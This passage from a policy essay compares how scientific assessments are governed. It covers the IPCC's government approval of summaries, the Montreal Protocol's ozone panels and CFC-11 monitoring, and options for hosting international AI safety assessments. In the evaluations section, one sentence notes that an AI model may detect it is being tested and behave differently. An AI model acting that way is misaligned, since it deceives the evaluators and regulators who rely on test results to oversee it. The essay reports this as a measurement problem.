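The authors then proposed that the summary at least tell readers where to find the deleted figures in the full report. Saudi Arabia objected to that too. The Netherlands suggested a footnote recording its objection and listing the figures. At about 4:15 a.m., Brazil proposed adding a note to the chapters themselves, saying that income groups were scientifically relevant but not necessarily relevant to policy. None of these proposals passed, and the summary lost all its references to parts of the full report that mentioned income groups, as Saudi Arabia wanted.

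The figures stayed in the chapters and the technical summary, where officials could still find them. But when the working group accepted those longer texts, twelve countries, including India, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, recorded reservations about them (Raman, 2014, *Developing countries express reservations over IPCC Report*). A government can therefore join the consensus and still formally record reservations about the science.

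### Three-quarters of a section on cooperation

The summary's section on international cooperation, for which the Harvard economist Robert Stavins shared responsibility, lost even more. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) reproduces the letter of complaint he sent to the working group's leaders five days after the meeting.

The delegates reached his section at about 10 p.m. on the final Friday and soon sent it to a small group, which had two hours to produce an acceptable text. The group agreed only by removing whatever made any single government uncomfortable. It cut almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples under the headings. In more than one case, only one or two countries wanted a passage removed.

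Stavins did not blame the delegates. Several, perhaps most, also negotiated for their countries in the UN climate talks, so they had to approve a review of research on their own negotiations. He called this an irreconcilable conflict of interest. He advised the IPCC either to stop asking governments to approve the text on that subject unanimously or to stop asking scientists to cover it in the summary. He also wanted the IPCC to publicise the technical summary and the chapter summaries, which governments had not edited.

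A government can dispute a sentence about temperature only by attacking the measurements, but it may object to a sentence about whether a treaty works because the sentence could weaken its position in next year's talks. Much of what officials ask about AI is like the treaty question, such as which safeguards work and which developers neglect them.

### What the participants disagreed about

In July 2014 the journal *Science* published three articles by people who had taken part in the mitigation report. They agreed on most of the facts but drew different lessons.

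Victor wrote the first with Reyer Gerlagh and Giovanni Baiocchi. They printed a chart that the governments had removed and argued that the deletions hid useful information, such as how trade affects emissions. Victor wanted a firmer separation between scientists and diplomats but doubted that governments would ever accept one. He thought that a body that needs consensus handles politically difficult subjects badly, and that the public should look to national assessments on those subjects.

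Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha defended government approval. They thought that insulating the summary further from governments would make it less relevant to policy, and proposed more discussion between authors and officials early in the process. Victor told Howard that this was too optimistic. The report's authors had received about 38,000 comments on their drafts, and almost none had given any sign of the fight over country data.

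That is a good argument against relying on written comments, but a weaker one against early meetings, because a delegate who doesn't comment on a draft may still reveal an objection when an author asks directly. Even so, some governments would have good reason to save their objections for the last night, when everyone is tired and the authors need an agreement.

In the third article, Ottmar Edenhofer, who co-chaired the working group, and Jan Minx, who ran its support staff, compared scientists to mapmakers and policymakers to navigators. They argued that scientists should map the routes to different climate goals and policymakers should choose among them. Edenhofer rejected the charge that governments had written the summary for themselves, according to *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments* (2014), a statement by PIK, his institute in Potsdam. He insisted that the summary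 was firmly based on science but admitted he would have liked more agreement on how to evaluate past climate policies.

Edenhofer's defence is correct about the sentences that remained in the final summary. None of the critics claimed that any of them were false. They complained that the summary was incomplete, and an official who reads only the summary cannot know what is missing, especially without the references.

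The IPCC depends on the authors' unpaid work and gains authority from their names, so Broome thought they might have saved the figures by jointly threatening to withdraw those names. Nobody organised such a threat. It was half past four in the morning, and the authors were scattered around the hall, some not fully awake.

### The glacier error and the review of 2010

Four years before Berlin, the IPCC had faced a different problem. A chapter of its 2007 assessment had wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. According to the Green European Journal, the date came from a typing error in a document the chapter cited, and should have been 2350.

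The false date was in a chapter, not in the summary for policymakers, so it had not gone through the governments' line-by-line approval. But it had passed through the expert and government reviews. A reviewer who knew the glaciers well could have caught it, but each specialist sees only a small part of such a long report.

The timing made the damage worse, because in 2009 somebody had published private emails between climate scientists, an affair known as "Climategate". The Green European Journal considers the resulting accusations of exaggeration false, but *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, a study of several environmental bodies, accuses the scientists of trying to minimise the influence of critics. Whoever is right about the emails, people who already distrusted the IPCC could now point to a mistake they could prove.

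The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the whole process. The council published its review in August 2010. Hicks and Ward, in a guide to how the reports are written, say the IPCC made improvements as a result. Governments adopted several of the changes at a meeting in Kampala in November 2011. The IPCC (2011) lists decisions on the transparency and quality of reviews, anonymous reviewing and the conduct of approval sessions.

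The amended procedures address the weakness that led to the glacier error. Authors who use material from outside the published literature must fully justify it and supply copies. A separate protocol sets out how the IPCC investigates possible mistakes and corrects them, so scientists and officials who find one can report it. The IPCC also adopted a detailed policy on conflicts of interest.

It is hard to measure how much trust these changes restored. They could not satisfy people who rejected climate science altogether. But the critics in 2014 were mostly the IPCC's own authors, who urged readers to trust the chapters more than the summary. An outside review also had an advantage over an internal one, because the people judging the procedures had not designed them.

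### Does approval make the findings too cautious?

The Berlin meeting is the best-known evidence that approval weakens findings, but one meeting may not be typical. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compared drafts of eight summaries from the 2007 and 2014 assessments with the final versions. According to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, large deletions of highly political material occurred in only a handful of cases.

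One of those researchers, Christopher Field, had co-chaired a working group, so he had an interest in the answer. Comparing drafts shows how much text governments changed, but a short deletion can matter more than a long one. The deleted income figures took up little space, yet many officials would have learned more from them than from several pages of agreed text.

Controversial findings can also survive. When governments approved the summary on physical science in September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the total carbon dioxide that people have released. This total largely determines how much the planet warms, so it implies a "carbon budget", a limit on future emissions. *Changing climate change*, a history of the idea, reports that the chapter's authors had heard about the objections in advance and prepared the text to withstand them.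 Delegates settled the budget last, but they kept it in the summary.

The carbon budget was easier to defend than the income groups because it rests on a physical relationship, and the authors could support every sentence with the literature. Nobody can show in the same way that income is the right basis for sorting countries, because another classification might suit a different question.

Some of the caution also comes from the scientists, so removing government approval would not remove all of it. Broome writes that the authors wanted the broadest possible consensus about the state of knowledge, and that this made them conservative even before delegates reviewed the summary. Pouget and colleagues mention a related accusation, that the IPCC has made its predictions of climate damage too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

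Government approval is therefore most likely to remove statements about which countries are responsible and which policies have worked. Officials may need those statements most when they choose a policy. The evidence does not support the broader criticism that approval makes the whole summary timid.

### Does approval bind governments to the findings?

Supporters of approval argue that it gives governments ownership of the text. SEI's *Political implications of data presentation*, a summary of the article by Dubash and his co-authors, argues that merely accepting a text does not give governments the same ownership, and that without that ownership the IPCC would be just another source of technical reports.

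Approving a finding makes it awkward for a government to deny later, though it does not oblige the government to cut its emissions. A delegate who agreed to a sentence in April can hardly tell other negotiators in November that the science is unknown. Agreement carries the most weight when the government would have preferred a weaker sentence, as China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil did with cumulative emissions.

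Negotiators use the summaries in the UN climate talks. *Knowledge Politics in the Context of International Climate Negotiations* (2023), from the German research institute SWP, treats them as a scientific basis for negotiation, and the synthesis report of March 2023 as one of the most important sources for the first Global Stocktake, the review of countries' progress under the Paris Agreement. But negotiators might also have used a strong summary that governments had not approved.

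Even when 195 governments approve a summary, their legislators may not know what it says. The study of British parliamentarians found that they underestimate how soon global emissions must peak, although their government had approved the summaries that explain it. A delegate may understand every word after a week of argument, but members of parliament were not there and still need a briefing, as they would for a report that scientists wrote alone.

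Government approval of the summary seems to help most in negotiations between governments, where those using the text are often those who approved it. It helps less with national laws, which depend on legislators who had no part in approving it.

### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Governments have to agree on the schedule of each cycle as well as the wording of its summaries, and the schedule became the main dispute in the seventh assessment, which began in July 2023. Many governments, including European Union members and small island states, wanted all three working groups to report in time for the second Global Stocktake, which is due to finish in 2028.

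India, China and Saudi Arabia were among the governments that resisted a compressed schedule, arguing that it would leave developing countries too little time to review drafts and would exclude research by their scientists. The concern is reasonable, since governments must read thousands of pages and some have very few people to do it. But a later date would also keep the newest assessment out of the review of how much each country has done, which would suit governments that expect criticism.

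The governments discussed the timetable at four meetings between January 2024 and October 2025, in Istanbul, Sofia, Hangzhou and Lima, without agreeing on it. They approved the outlines of the three reports in Hangzhou, so the authors could start work without knowing their deadline. The dispute shows that a government that cannot change a scientific finding can still reduce the finding's influence by delaying it.

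### The American withdrawal

The United States began to withdraw from the IPCC's work before it announced that it was leaving. In February 2025 it kept its officials away from the meeting in Hangzhou. NASA ended a contract for staff who supported the working group on mitigation, which Katherine Calvin, then NASA's chief scientist, co-chaired. On 7 January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations and agreements, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. His government's opposition to the two AI assessments became public the next month.

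The IPCC relies on voluntary contributions, and the United States had long been one of the largest contributors. Other governments can replace the money, but they also have to replace staff who know the process. The IPCC has little money to spare. Broome recalls that it held meetings wherever a government offered to pay, which took him to Lima, Wellington and Addis Ababa.

American scientists can still take part because observer organisations can nominate authors. In 2025, American universities with observer status formed an alliance to nominate scientists when the federal government did not. Supporting these scientists is now harder, because authors are unpaid and often depend on their governments for travel costs. A university may cover a professor's flights, but a scientist at a federal agency also needs permission to attend.

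Under the IPCC's procedures, every country that belongs to the United Nations or the World Meteorological Organization is a member. By this definition, the United States remains a member despite its withdrawal for as long as it belongs to either organisation, even if it stops paying and sending delegates. A later president could send a delegation back without asking other governments to readmit the country.

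Until then, the other governments can approve a summary without American consent, because approval requires agreement only among those taking part. But if an American official later disputes a sentence, nobody can reply that the United States agreed to it.

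## The ozone assessments: independent science tied to a treaty

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty that governments adopted in 1987, controls industrial chemicals that destroy ozone. The treaty's 198 parties share one set of scientific assessments, as members of the climate panel do. They put questions to experts, who write the answers. Unlike the panel's members, the parties don't approve the summary line by line.

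### How governments put questions to the panels

The treaty sets the timetable for the assessments. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, the parties must review the treaty's controls at least every four years, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. At least a year before each review, they convene expert panels and decide who will sit on them and what they will study. The panels then have a year to report.

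There are three standing panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel draws on hundreds of scientists to assess the state of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies what ozone loss does to health and nature, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies substitutes and costs. Governments also give the panels extra tasks. In 1992, for example, they asked the technology panel to report every year on progress in replacing ozone-depleting chemicals and on how much the alternatives warm the climate, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/13*.

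The scientists finish the main assessment themselves. The 2026 edition's timetable, from NOAA (the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere), includes two rounds of outside review and a week in Geneva to settle the executive summary. The scientists then send the text to the secretariat. Neither the timetable nor Article 6 includes a step at which governments approve the text.

Governments have more influence over the technology panel, because they nominate and appoint its members. But the Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP Primer* explains that members cannot be current government representatives and must not take instructions from governments or industry. The panel works by consensus but must reflect minority views. It does not recommend policy or judge national plans. About half the members should come from developing countries, though all meetings and reports are in English.

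Richer countries pay into a fund that helps developing countries comply with the treaty. In 2026 the technology panel estimated that the fund would need $1.28 billion to $1.76 billion for 2027–2029. Governments questioned the panel about this estimate in Bangkok that July, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). In reply to Japan, the panel admitted that it had been optimistic in assuming that 19 more developing countries would ratify the treaty's latest amendment. The United States, which five months earlier had voted against appointing the UN's AI panel, complained of "maximalist" scenarios.

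In November the parties settled on $695 million, almost half of it left over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. That is little more than half the panel's lowest estimate in July. Governments rejected the panel's estimate without having to rewrite the experts' report.

The parties can also avoid asking a question. At the Bangkok meeting, Lesotho proposed requesting more information on nitrous oxide, which it called the last ozone-depleting substance outside the treaty's controls, but then withdrew the proposal. The science panel's co-chairs can partly make up for this by raising new issues with the parties without being asked, as WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026) notes.

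### What the assessments of the 1980s contributed

In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, could destroy ozone. For years, nobody could reliably estimate how much. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 16% in 1979 but at 2–4% in 1984, and opponents of controls could point to the falling estimates. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research and monitoring but did not require them to cut CFCs.

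NASA, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme and several other agencies then sponsored a joint assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, by about 150 scientists. They reported that the amount of the two main CFCs in the air had nearly doubled in ten years. They calculated that if emissions continued at the 1980 rate, the ozone layer would eventually lose about 9% on average. When talks on cuts began in December 1986, governments on both sides could start from the same figures instead of each choosing the national study that suited it.

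In Montreal, governments decided to halve the use of CFCs by the end of the century. The assessment did not prescribe that target, and no calculation pointed to exactly one half. The United States had wanted a near-total phase-out, and the European Community, whose companies exported CFCs, had wanted a much smaller cut.

Other causes also helped bring about the treaty. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so American producers had already lost that market and had reason to want the same rules for foreign competitors. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support international limits in 1986 and expected that it could develop substitutes if regulation created a market for them. Members of Congress threatened trade restrictions against countries that did not act. The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 had alarmed the public, although scientists had not yet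 established its cause when governments adopted the treaty.

The assessments had a clearer effect after 1987, because governments could tighten the treaty's limits without negotiating a new one. In March 1988, scientists on a panel organised by NASA concluded that CFCs were probably the main cause of the ozone hole, and DuPont announced within days that it would stop making them. The treaty's own panels first reported in 1989, according to *Assessment Panels*, an archived account of their work. In London in 1990, the parties tightened the schedule, added ten more CFCs and created the fund for developing countries.

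### CFC-11: from a measurement to a response

Manufacturers used CFC-11 mainly to make insulating foam. The treaty required all countries to stop producing it by 2010, and they were reporting almost no production. Stephen Montzka of NOAA and his colleagues still kept measuring it in air from remote places such as Mauna Loa in Hawaii.

Scientists estimate a year's emissions from these samples by adding the change in the total amount of the gas in the air to the amount that sunlight destroys in the stratosphere. From 2002 to 2012 the concentration fell steadily, but afterwards it fell only about half as fast. In *Nature* in May 2018, Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, with an uncertainty of 5,000 tonnes either way. They warned that changes in the stratosphere might account for as much as half of the apparent increase. But the difference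 in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north.

The remote stations could not show which country was responsible. To find out, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used frequent readings from two islands, Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. When the wind blows from eastern China, emissions there push the readings above the normal background. A computer model of the winds can then estimate where the gas behind those peaks came from and how much was released.

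In 2019 Rigby and colleagues reported that eastern China's emissions had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly because of increases around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained at least 40–60% of the global rise. They could not trace the rest because many parts of the world have no suitable station nearby.

Governments had begun to respond before the 2019 study. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had confirmed using CFC-11. That November the parties asked the science and technology panels to report on the emissions and their possible sources. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal production sites. The quantities they reported finding were far smaller than the measured emissions, so a government relying on inspections alone would have thought the problem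 was minor.

Two studies in *Nature* in February 2021 found that emissions had fallen. Montzka and colleagues estimated a global drop of 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about 52,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes below the annual level of 2014–2017.

The exposure of the illegal production may not explain the whole decline. Park and colleagues also found that emissions of related chemicals had begun to fall one to two years earlier, which suggests that production was declining in 2017 or 2018, perhaps before the first study came out. Chinese enforcement probably still contributed. Whatever the cause, other governments could confirm the decline without relying on China's account.

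### Why the measurements worked, and where they fall short

CFC-11 is the same molecule everywhere, so laboratories in different countries can measure it and compare results. Air also crosses borders, and China could not stop anyone from measuring the air over South Korea. The Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), an international network separate from NOAA's, has also taken measurements since 1978.

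The treaty gave governments a way to act on the finding. Legal production should have been close to zero, so a large rise in emissions suggested that somebody was breaking the rules. The parties met every year and already had a committee to deal with violations. They can also restrict trade. In November 2025, they suspended North Korea's trade in one group of controlled chemicals, the first such suspension.

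The same arrangements have not solved the problem of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making a refrigerant. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) puts global emissions at about 14,200 tonnes in 2023. Based on known sources and the reductions that countries report, emissions should have been between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes. The gap has persisted for years, and known sources do not explain it.

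Global measurements can reveal errors in countries' reports without showing which countries made them. After the CFC-11 case, the science panel concluded that regional monitoring was too sparse to find the source of unexpected emissions. In 2021 the parties asked for a study of the monitoring gaps, but they did not advance pilot projects to fill them until 2025.

The treaty's exemptions are another weakness. Companies may still use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, because governments assumed that only 0.5% would leak. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) challenge this reasoning. In November 2025, the parties had postponed a decision on these uses, so even a treaty with its own scientists can leave a known problem unresolved.

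The ozone layer remains on course to recover. *Ozone layer recovers, limiting global warming by 0.5 Celsius* (Braun, 2023) reports the 2022 assessment's projection that the layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NASA scientist Paul Newman attributed its size to unusually strong polar winds, according to Rediff's *Ozone Layer Healing* (2026). Without the long record, a bad year could look like evidence that the treaty had failed. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

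### National budgets behind the international record

No single government controls all the measurements, but the system depends heavily on the United States. Two of the science panel's four co-chairs work for NOAA and NASA, and NASA helps pay for AGAGE. According to NOAA's *GML Review Response Plan 2026* (2026), Congress requires NOAA to monitor ozone and the compounds that deplete it, and the agency's Global Monitoring Laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, does this work.

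In February 2026 the federal government paused grants that pay many of the laboratory's scientists. In April the University of Colorado warned 42 of them that it would put them on unpaid leave, according to KUNC's *Half of staff at Boulder’s NOAA Global Monitoring Lab face furloughs* (2026). Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing* reports that some staff had to stop work before the government released the money on 16 April.

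The laboratory could face a longer interruption. The Trump administration's proposed 2026 budget would have eliminated all of NOAA's research laboratories, including the one in Boulder, according to a list from Senator Cantwell's office (2025). The Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* reports that Congress provided more than the administration requested, but that the administration again proposed closing NOAA's research office in its 2027 budget.

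Japan has also reduced its role. Dulguerov and colleagues report the closure of regional centres there that helped keep ozone instruments accurate across Asia and the south-west Pacific. The instruments have to detect changes of a few per cent over decades, so a small drift in one of them could look like a change in the ozone layer.

### Evaluations and incident reports are weaker substitutes

AI's nearest equivalent to an air sample is an evaluation, in which testers give a model a set of tasks and score the results. These scores are harder to compare than tonnes of CFC-11. METR's time horizons, for example, are hard to compare when they come from different sets of tasks. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

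Limited independent access is a larger problem. Anyone can question a public chatbot or download an open-weight model, much as anyone can sample the air outside a factory. But companies use some of their most capable models only internally. The UN panel had to rely largely on company evidence even when it studied the Hugging Face attack.

In that attack, Hugging Face served as a kind of monitoring station. Like the station in Hawaii, it could detect the problem but not identify its source. Incident reports usually begin when somebody notices harm or an intrusion, so they can miss dangerous behaviour that stays inside a company.

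AI has no treaty comparable to the Montreal Protocol. California and the European Union have rules for developers within their own jurisdictions, but no worldwide body has agreed limits for judging test results or a duty to respond when a developer exceeds them. Governments could improve the measurements before they agree on such a treaty, by running the same tests in several countries and agreeing on which incidents companies must report. The Vienna Convention is a precedent, because in it governments agreed to cooperate on monitoring ozone two years before they agreed to cut CFCs.

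## One assessment or several: the cases compared

The two AI assessments differ from each other, and from the older assessments of climate and ozone, in who writes them, who controls the text and which officials have to use it.

| | AI Safety Report | UN AI panel | Climate panel (IPCC) | Ozone science panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the authors | The Chair | The UN Secretary-General proposes 40 members, and the General Assembly appoints them | Elected officers, mainly from nominations by governments and observer organisations | The treaty's parties settle the panel's membership |
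| Last word on the text | The writers, with the Chair settling disputes | The members, by broad consensus | Governments on the summary, authors on the chapters | The scientists |
| Scope | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Climate science, impacts and mitigation | State of the ozone layer |
| Interval | About a year, with some shorter updates | A year, with briefs on single subjects | Five to seven years | Four years or less |
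| Main evidence | Published research, preprints, company documents | Published studies, company disclosures | Mostly peer-reviewed research | Measurements of the air and research based on them |
| Link to a decision-making body | None, but editions come out before AI summits | Briefs the General Assembly and reports to the Global Dialogue | Negotiators use it in the UN climate talks | The treaty's parties must use it to review their controls |
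| United States | Nominee in 2025, declined to back the 2026 edition | Voted against appointing the members | Ordered its own withdrawal in January 2026 | Party to the treaty, and its agencies employ two of the four co-chairs |
| China | Nominee on the advisory panel | Voted for appointing the members | Takes part | Party to the treaty |

A government may leave an assessment even if it controls the text. The United States could have blocked any sentence of a climate summary, but it left anyway. It has no such power over the ozone assessments, yet it is still a party to the ozone treaty. That doesn't show much support for ozone research, since the Trump administration has tried to close the laboratories that do much of it. A veto over the AI assessments would probably not have kept the United States in them. China has stayed in all four assessments, each with a different procedure, so its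 support is little help in choosing among the procedures.

Government approval is only one reason for long gaps between assessments. Scientists have the final say over the text of the ozone assessment, yet they publish it only about every four years, which suits an ozone layer that takes decades to recover. AI changes too fast for a four-year interval, and a yearly report leaves little time for delegates to negotiate a summary as they do for the climate panel.

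The ozone panel has the closest link to decisions because a treaty obliges its readers to use the results. Neither AI assessment can create such a link by changing its own rules.

### The proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues developed their proposal at a workshop in July 2024, when the UN panel existed only in drafts of the Global Digital Compact. They concluded that no single assessment could be fast, broad, rigorous and widely supported at once.

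Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports with opposite strengths. Governments and scientists would write the first together at the UN, over several years. It would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, perhaps with separate working groups, so that countries with little AI industry would also find it useful. The negotiations would also be useful in themselves, because the officials who took part would go on to deal with AI in other international bodies and at home. Pouget and colleagues accepted that such a report would be slow and less independent.

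The second report would come out at least once a year and cover only the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text. Governments might endorse the questions but would not help draft the answers, so the writers could include forecasts and scenarios, which delegates would be tempted to bargain over. Unlike the British-led report, this one would have a permanent home, long-term funding and a lasting mandate.

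The UN could formally request the annual report as evidence for its own report, and the two teams could share some experts and observers. Pouget and colleagues did not want the two linked too closely. If the annual report had to wait for a UN decision, it would lose its speed. If the UN relied on it as the only source on advanced AI, countries that had little part in writing it might reject both reports.

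They also looked for a way to obtain unpublished company data. Trusted intermediaries could collect test results and figures on how people use AI, then remove or combine sensitive details before publication. Governments would probably need to add reporting requirements or legal protection for companies that share data, since companies otherwise have little reason to disclose unfavorable information.

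### Four tests for a host

The second report needed an organisation to run it, and Pouget and colleagues proposed four tests for choosing one:

1. Competence: it has the money, contacts, expertise and experience.
2. Independence: it can learn from governments and companies without any of them capturing it.
3. Robustness: political and commercial disputes among its members or funders do not distort the work.
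4. Inclusiveness: a broad range of countries takes part, including at least those most involved in developing and deploying advanced AI.

They rated three candidates, and described the ratings as first indications, relative to one another.

| Candidate | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
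| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI. By August 2024, ten countries and the European Union had committed to creating one and planned to form a network, but most countries had none. Some institutes had good technical staff and close contact with companies, but the institutes were young and very uneven.

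The OECD already produced annual expert reports, such as its *Economic Outlook*, and had worked on AI for some time. But it had only 38 members, mostly wealthy and not including China, and generally needed their consensus. Other countries had sometimes resisted its attempts to lead beyond its membership, as in recent negotiations on a global tax treaty.

The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that brings together scientific organisations from around the world, was the most independent of the three. Its weakness was that funding often came project by project. Another limit is that robust findings do not guarantee quick agreement among governments. The council's committee on Antarctic research has produced robust findings on climate change in Antarctica, but governments have been negotiating over protected areas in the Southern Ocean since 2002.

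### How the plan compares with events

The UN's AI panel most resembles UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on atomic radiation, which Pouget and colleagues had considered as a model but thought less suitable than the one they recommended. Scientists write the panel's reports, and governments approve none of the text. Governments supply UNSCEAR with data and review its drafts without approving them, but they have no formal right to review the AI panel's drafts. UNSCEAR's approach works partly because radiation science is fairly stable, only 31 countries sit on the committee, and it avoids assessing the technology's economic benefits. The AI panel studies a much faster-moving subject, has members from 37 countries, and devotes a whole chapter to the economy.

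Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN could dilute the discussion of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every government. They were partly right about dilution, since the panel's preliminary report gave loss of control only a few paragraphs. But the panel's brief on the Hugging Face attack covered the subject in more depth two months later.

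The second half is harder to judge. The Assembly's vote gave the panel some legitimacy, but delegates have never had to argue through a finding together, and having them do so was the main attraction of a government-drafted report. However, governments took eleven months to settle the panel's terms and still left out how it should prepare reports. If they had also needed to agree on the text, very probably nothing would have appeared by July 2026.

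Less detailed approval might have been a compromise. Governments approve the summaries of IPBES, the UN-linked biodiversity platform, but they usually scrutinize each line less than they do at the climate panel. The platform also sets up working groups as it needs them and uses government reports and indigenous knowledge alongside academic research. This flexibility made its work less consistent, and a 2019 review suggested it should do more to inform policy.

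The AI Safety Report is much closer to the second half of the plan. It is annual, narrow in scope and controlled by its writers, and the 2026 edition includes forecasts and scenarios. It still has no permanent host. Pouget and colleagues thought Britain might need to continue until another host was ready, and Britain is still hosting it more than two years later.

By their tests, Britain is a competent host, and it leaves the wording to the scientists. But the report no longer meets even those tests' minimum for inclusiveness, because the American government does not take part.

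### Has the institutes' network proved robust?

The network's one "strong" rating was for robustness. Pouget and colleagues reasoned that a small group of friendly countries doing technical work was unlikely to disagree dramatically, though they advised some caution because the institutes belong to governments.

That rating now looks too generous. The main American testing agency has a budget of about $15 million a year, about a sixth of the nearly $90 million that Britain's institute has, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Yet the United States has far more to test, since American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

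Politics has also complicated cooperation between the two governments. The Hong Kong outlet etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」* summarises the *State of AI Report 2026*, which the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes annually. According to this summary, the White House has told leading American developers to pass a national security review before they give new models to the British institute. This account is second-hand, and requiring a review does not mean refusing access. But if the account is right, British testers now need the US government's permission to examine the most important models.

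China would be difficult to include even if every member wanted it. Delo reports that the country has no central body specialising in AI safety. Its internet regulator, its industry ministry and several other agencies share the work, and many of the best technical experts belong to private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models. The network would have to decide which of these to invite and find out whether the one it chose could share any results.

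This makes the International Science Council look like a better host than it did in 2024, although it does not show that the network has collapsed. A quarrel between two governments would matter less to a body that does not belong to them. The council would still need reliable funding, which several governments and foundations would have to promise for years at a time. So far, Britain has not promised to fund a third edition of even its own report.

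### One UN report

Some of the difficulty would disappear if governments relied on the UN alone. A small ministry would have one report to read each year, with one definition of loss of control instead of two. Pouget and colleagues conceded that if only one process were possible, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

There is also a scientific argument for a single process. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* argues that parallel efforts are usually good for research, even when they overlap, but may be bad for forming a consensus. The aim of a consensus is one collective view where experts can reach one, but separate groups may settle on different views.

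The drawback is that all the evidence would depend on one political process. Governments could weaken or close the panel when they review the Global Digital Compact. The UN is also about to change its leader, and Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that António Guterres is leaving at a critical time for AI governance. His successor will presumably select the next 40 members before the current terms end in 2029. A Secretary-General who is less interested in AI, or more eager to please a particular government, could do a good deal of damage without changing any rule.

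A second assessment is insurance against this. It would be better insurance if the two did not have the same person at the top.

### Consensus led by a conference

Scientists could also organise a consensus without governments. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the Californian study, proposes that NeurIPS should establish what AI researchers agree on. NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious AI conferences, and more than 16,000 people attended it in person in 2024.

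He thinks the AI Safety Report should stick to summarising evidence, which already takes more than 100 people many months. He considers the AI summits too political. At the first one, Vice-President Kamala Harris wanted to address the "full spectrum of AI risk". At the Paris summit, her successor, J.D. Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety.

Bommasani suggests three inexpensive trials. In the first, a standing working group would deliberate throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference. In the second, a special track would publish surveys of scientists' opinions and analyses of conflicting studies. In the third, the organizers would hold debates on disputed questions and survey researchers before and after the conference to find out how far they agree.

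He suggests starting with two subjects, testing methods and computing thresholds. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but researchers have not agreed on which methods those are. They also disagree about thresholds like the one in an executive order under President Joe Biden, which applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers support such thresholds, some think they are a poor guide to risk, and others would use them only in combination with other measures.

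Many researchers would object that policy is outside the conference's scope. Bommasani replies that NeurIPS already invites papers on AI policy and has widened its scope many times. He tells those who think the field is too divided that people with opposite views of AI's future can still agree on how to measure AI, or on what research would reduce their uncertainty. This second reply is convincing for tests and thresholds but less so for loss of control, and Bommasani acknowledges criticism that the climate panel's search for consensus led it to play down extreme outcomes.

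Industry influence is a bigger problem, because AI companies help to fund the conference and their employees attend in large numbers and hold some of its leading positions. Bommasani would rely on rules like the ones NeurIPS uses for conflicts of interest in paper reviews. Those rules might satisfy researchers, but a government that distrusts American companies would probably want more.

No government would have asked for NeurIPS's results, either, and the Global Biodiversity Assessment had little influence for much the same reason. NeurIPS seems better suited to answering a few technical questions, and the AI Safety Report and the UN panel could then cite its answers.

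### National assessments without a common text

Governments could instead assess AI separately and compare their conclusions. National teams can use secret material and tailor their reports to their own country's laws. Their work can also have influence abroad. Pouget and colleagues note that the UN drew on the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change commissioned by the British government, without a formal arrangement to do so.

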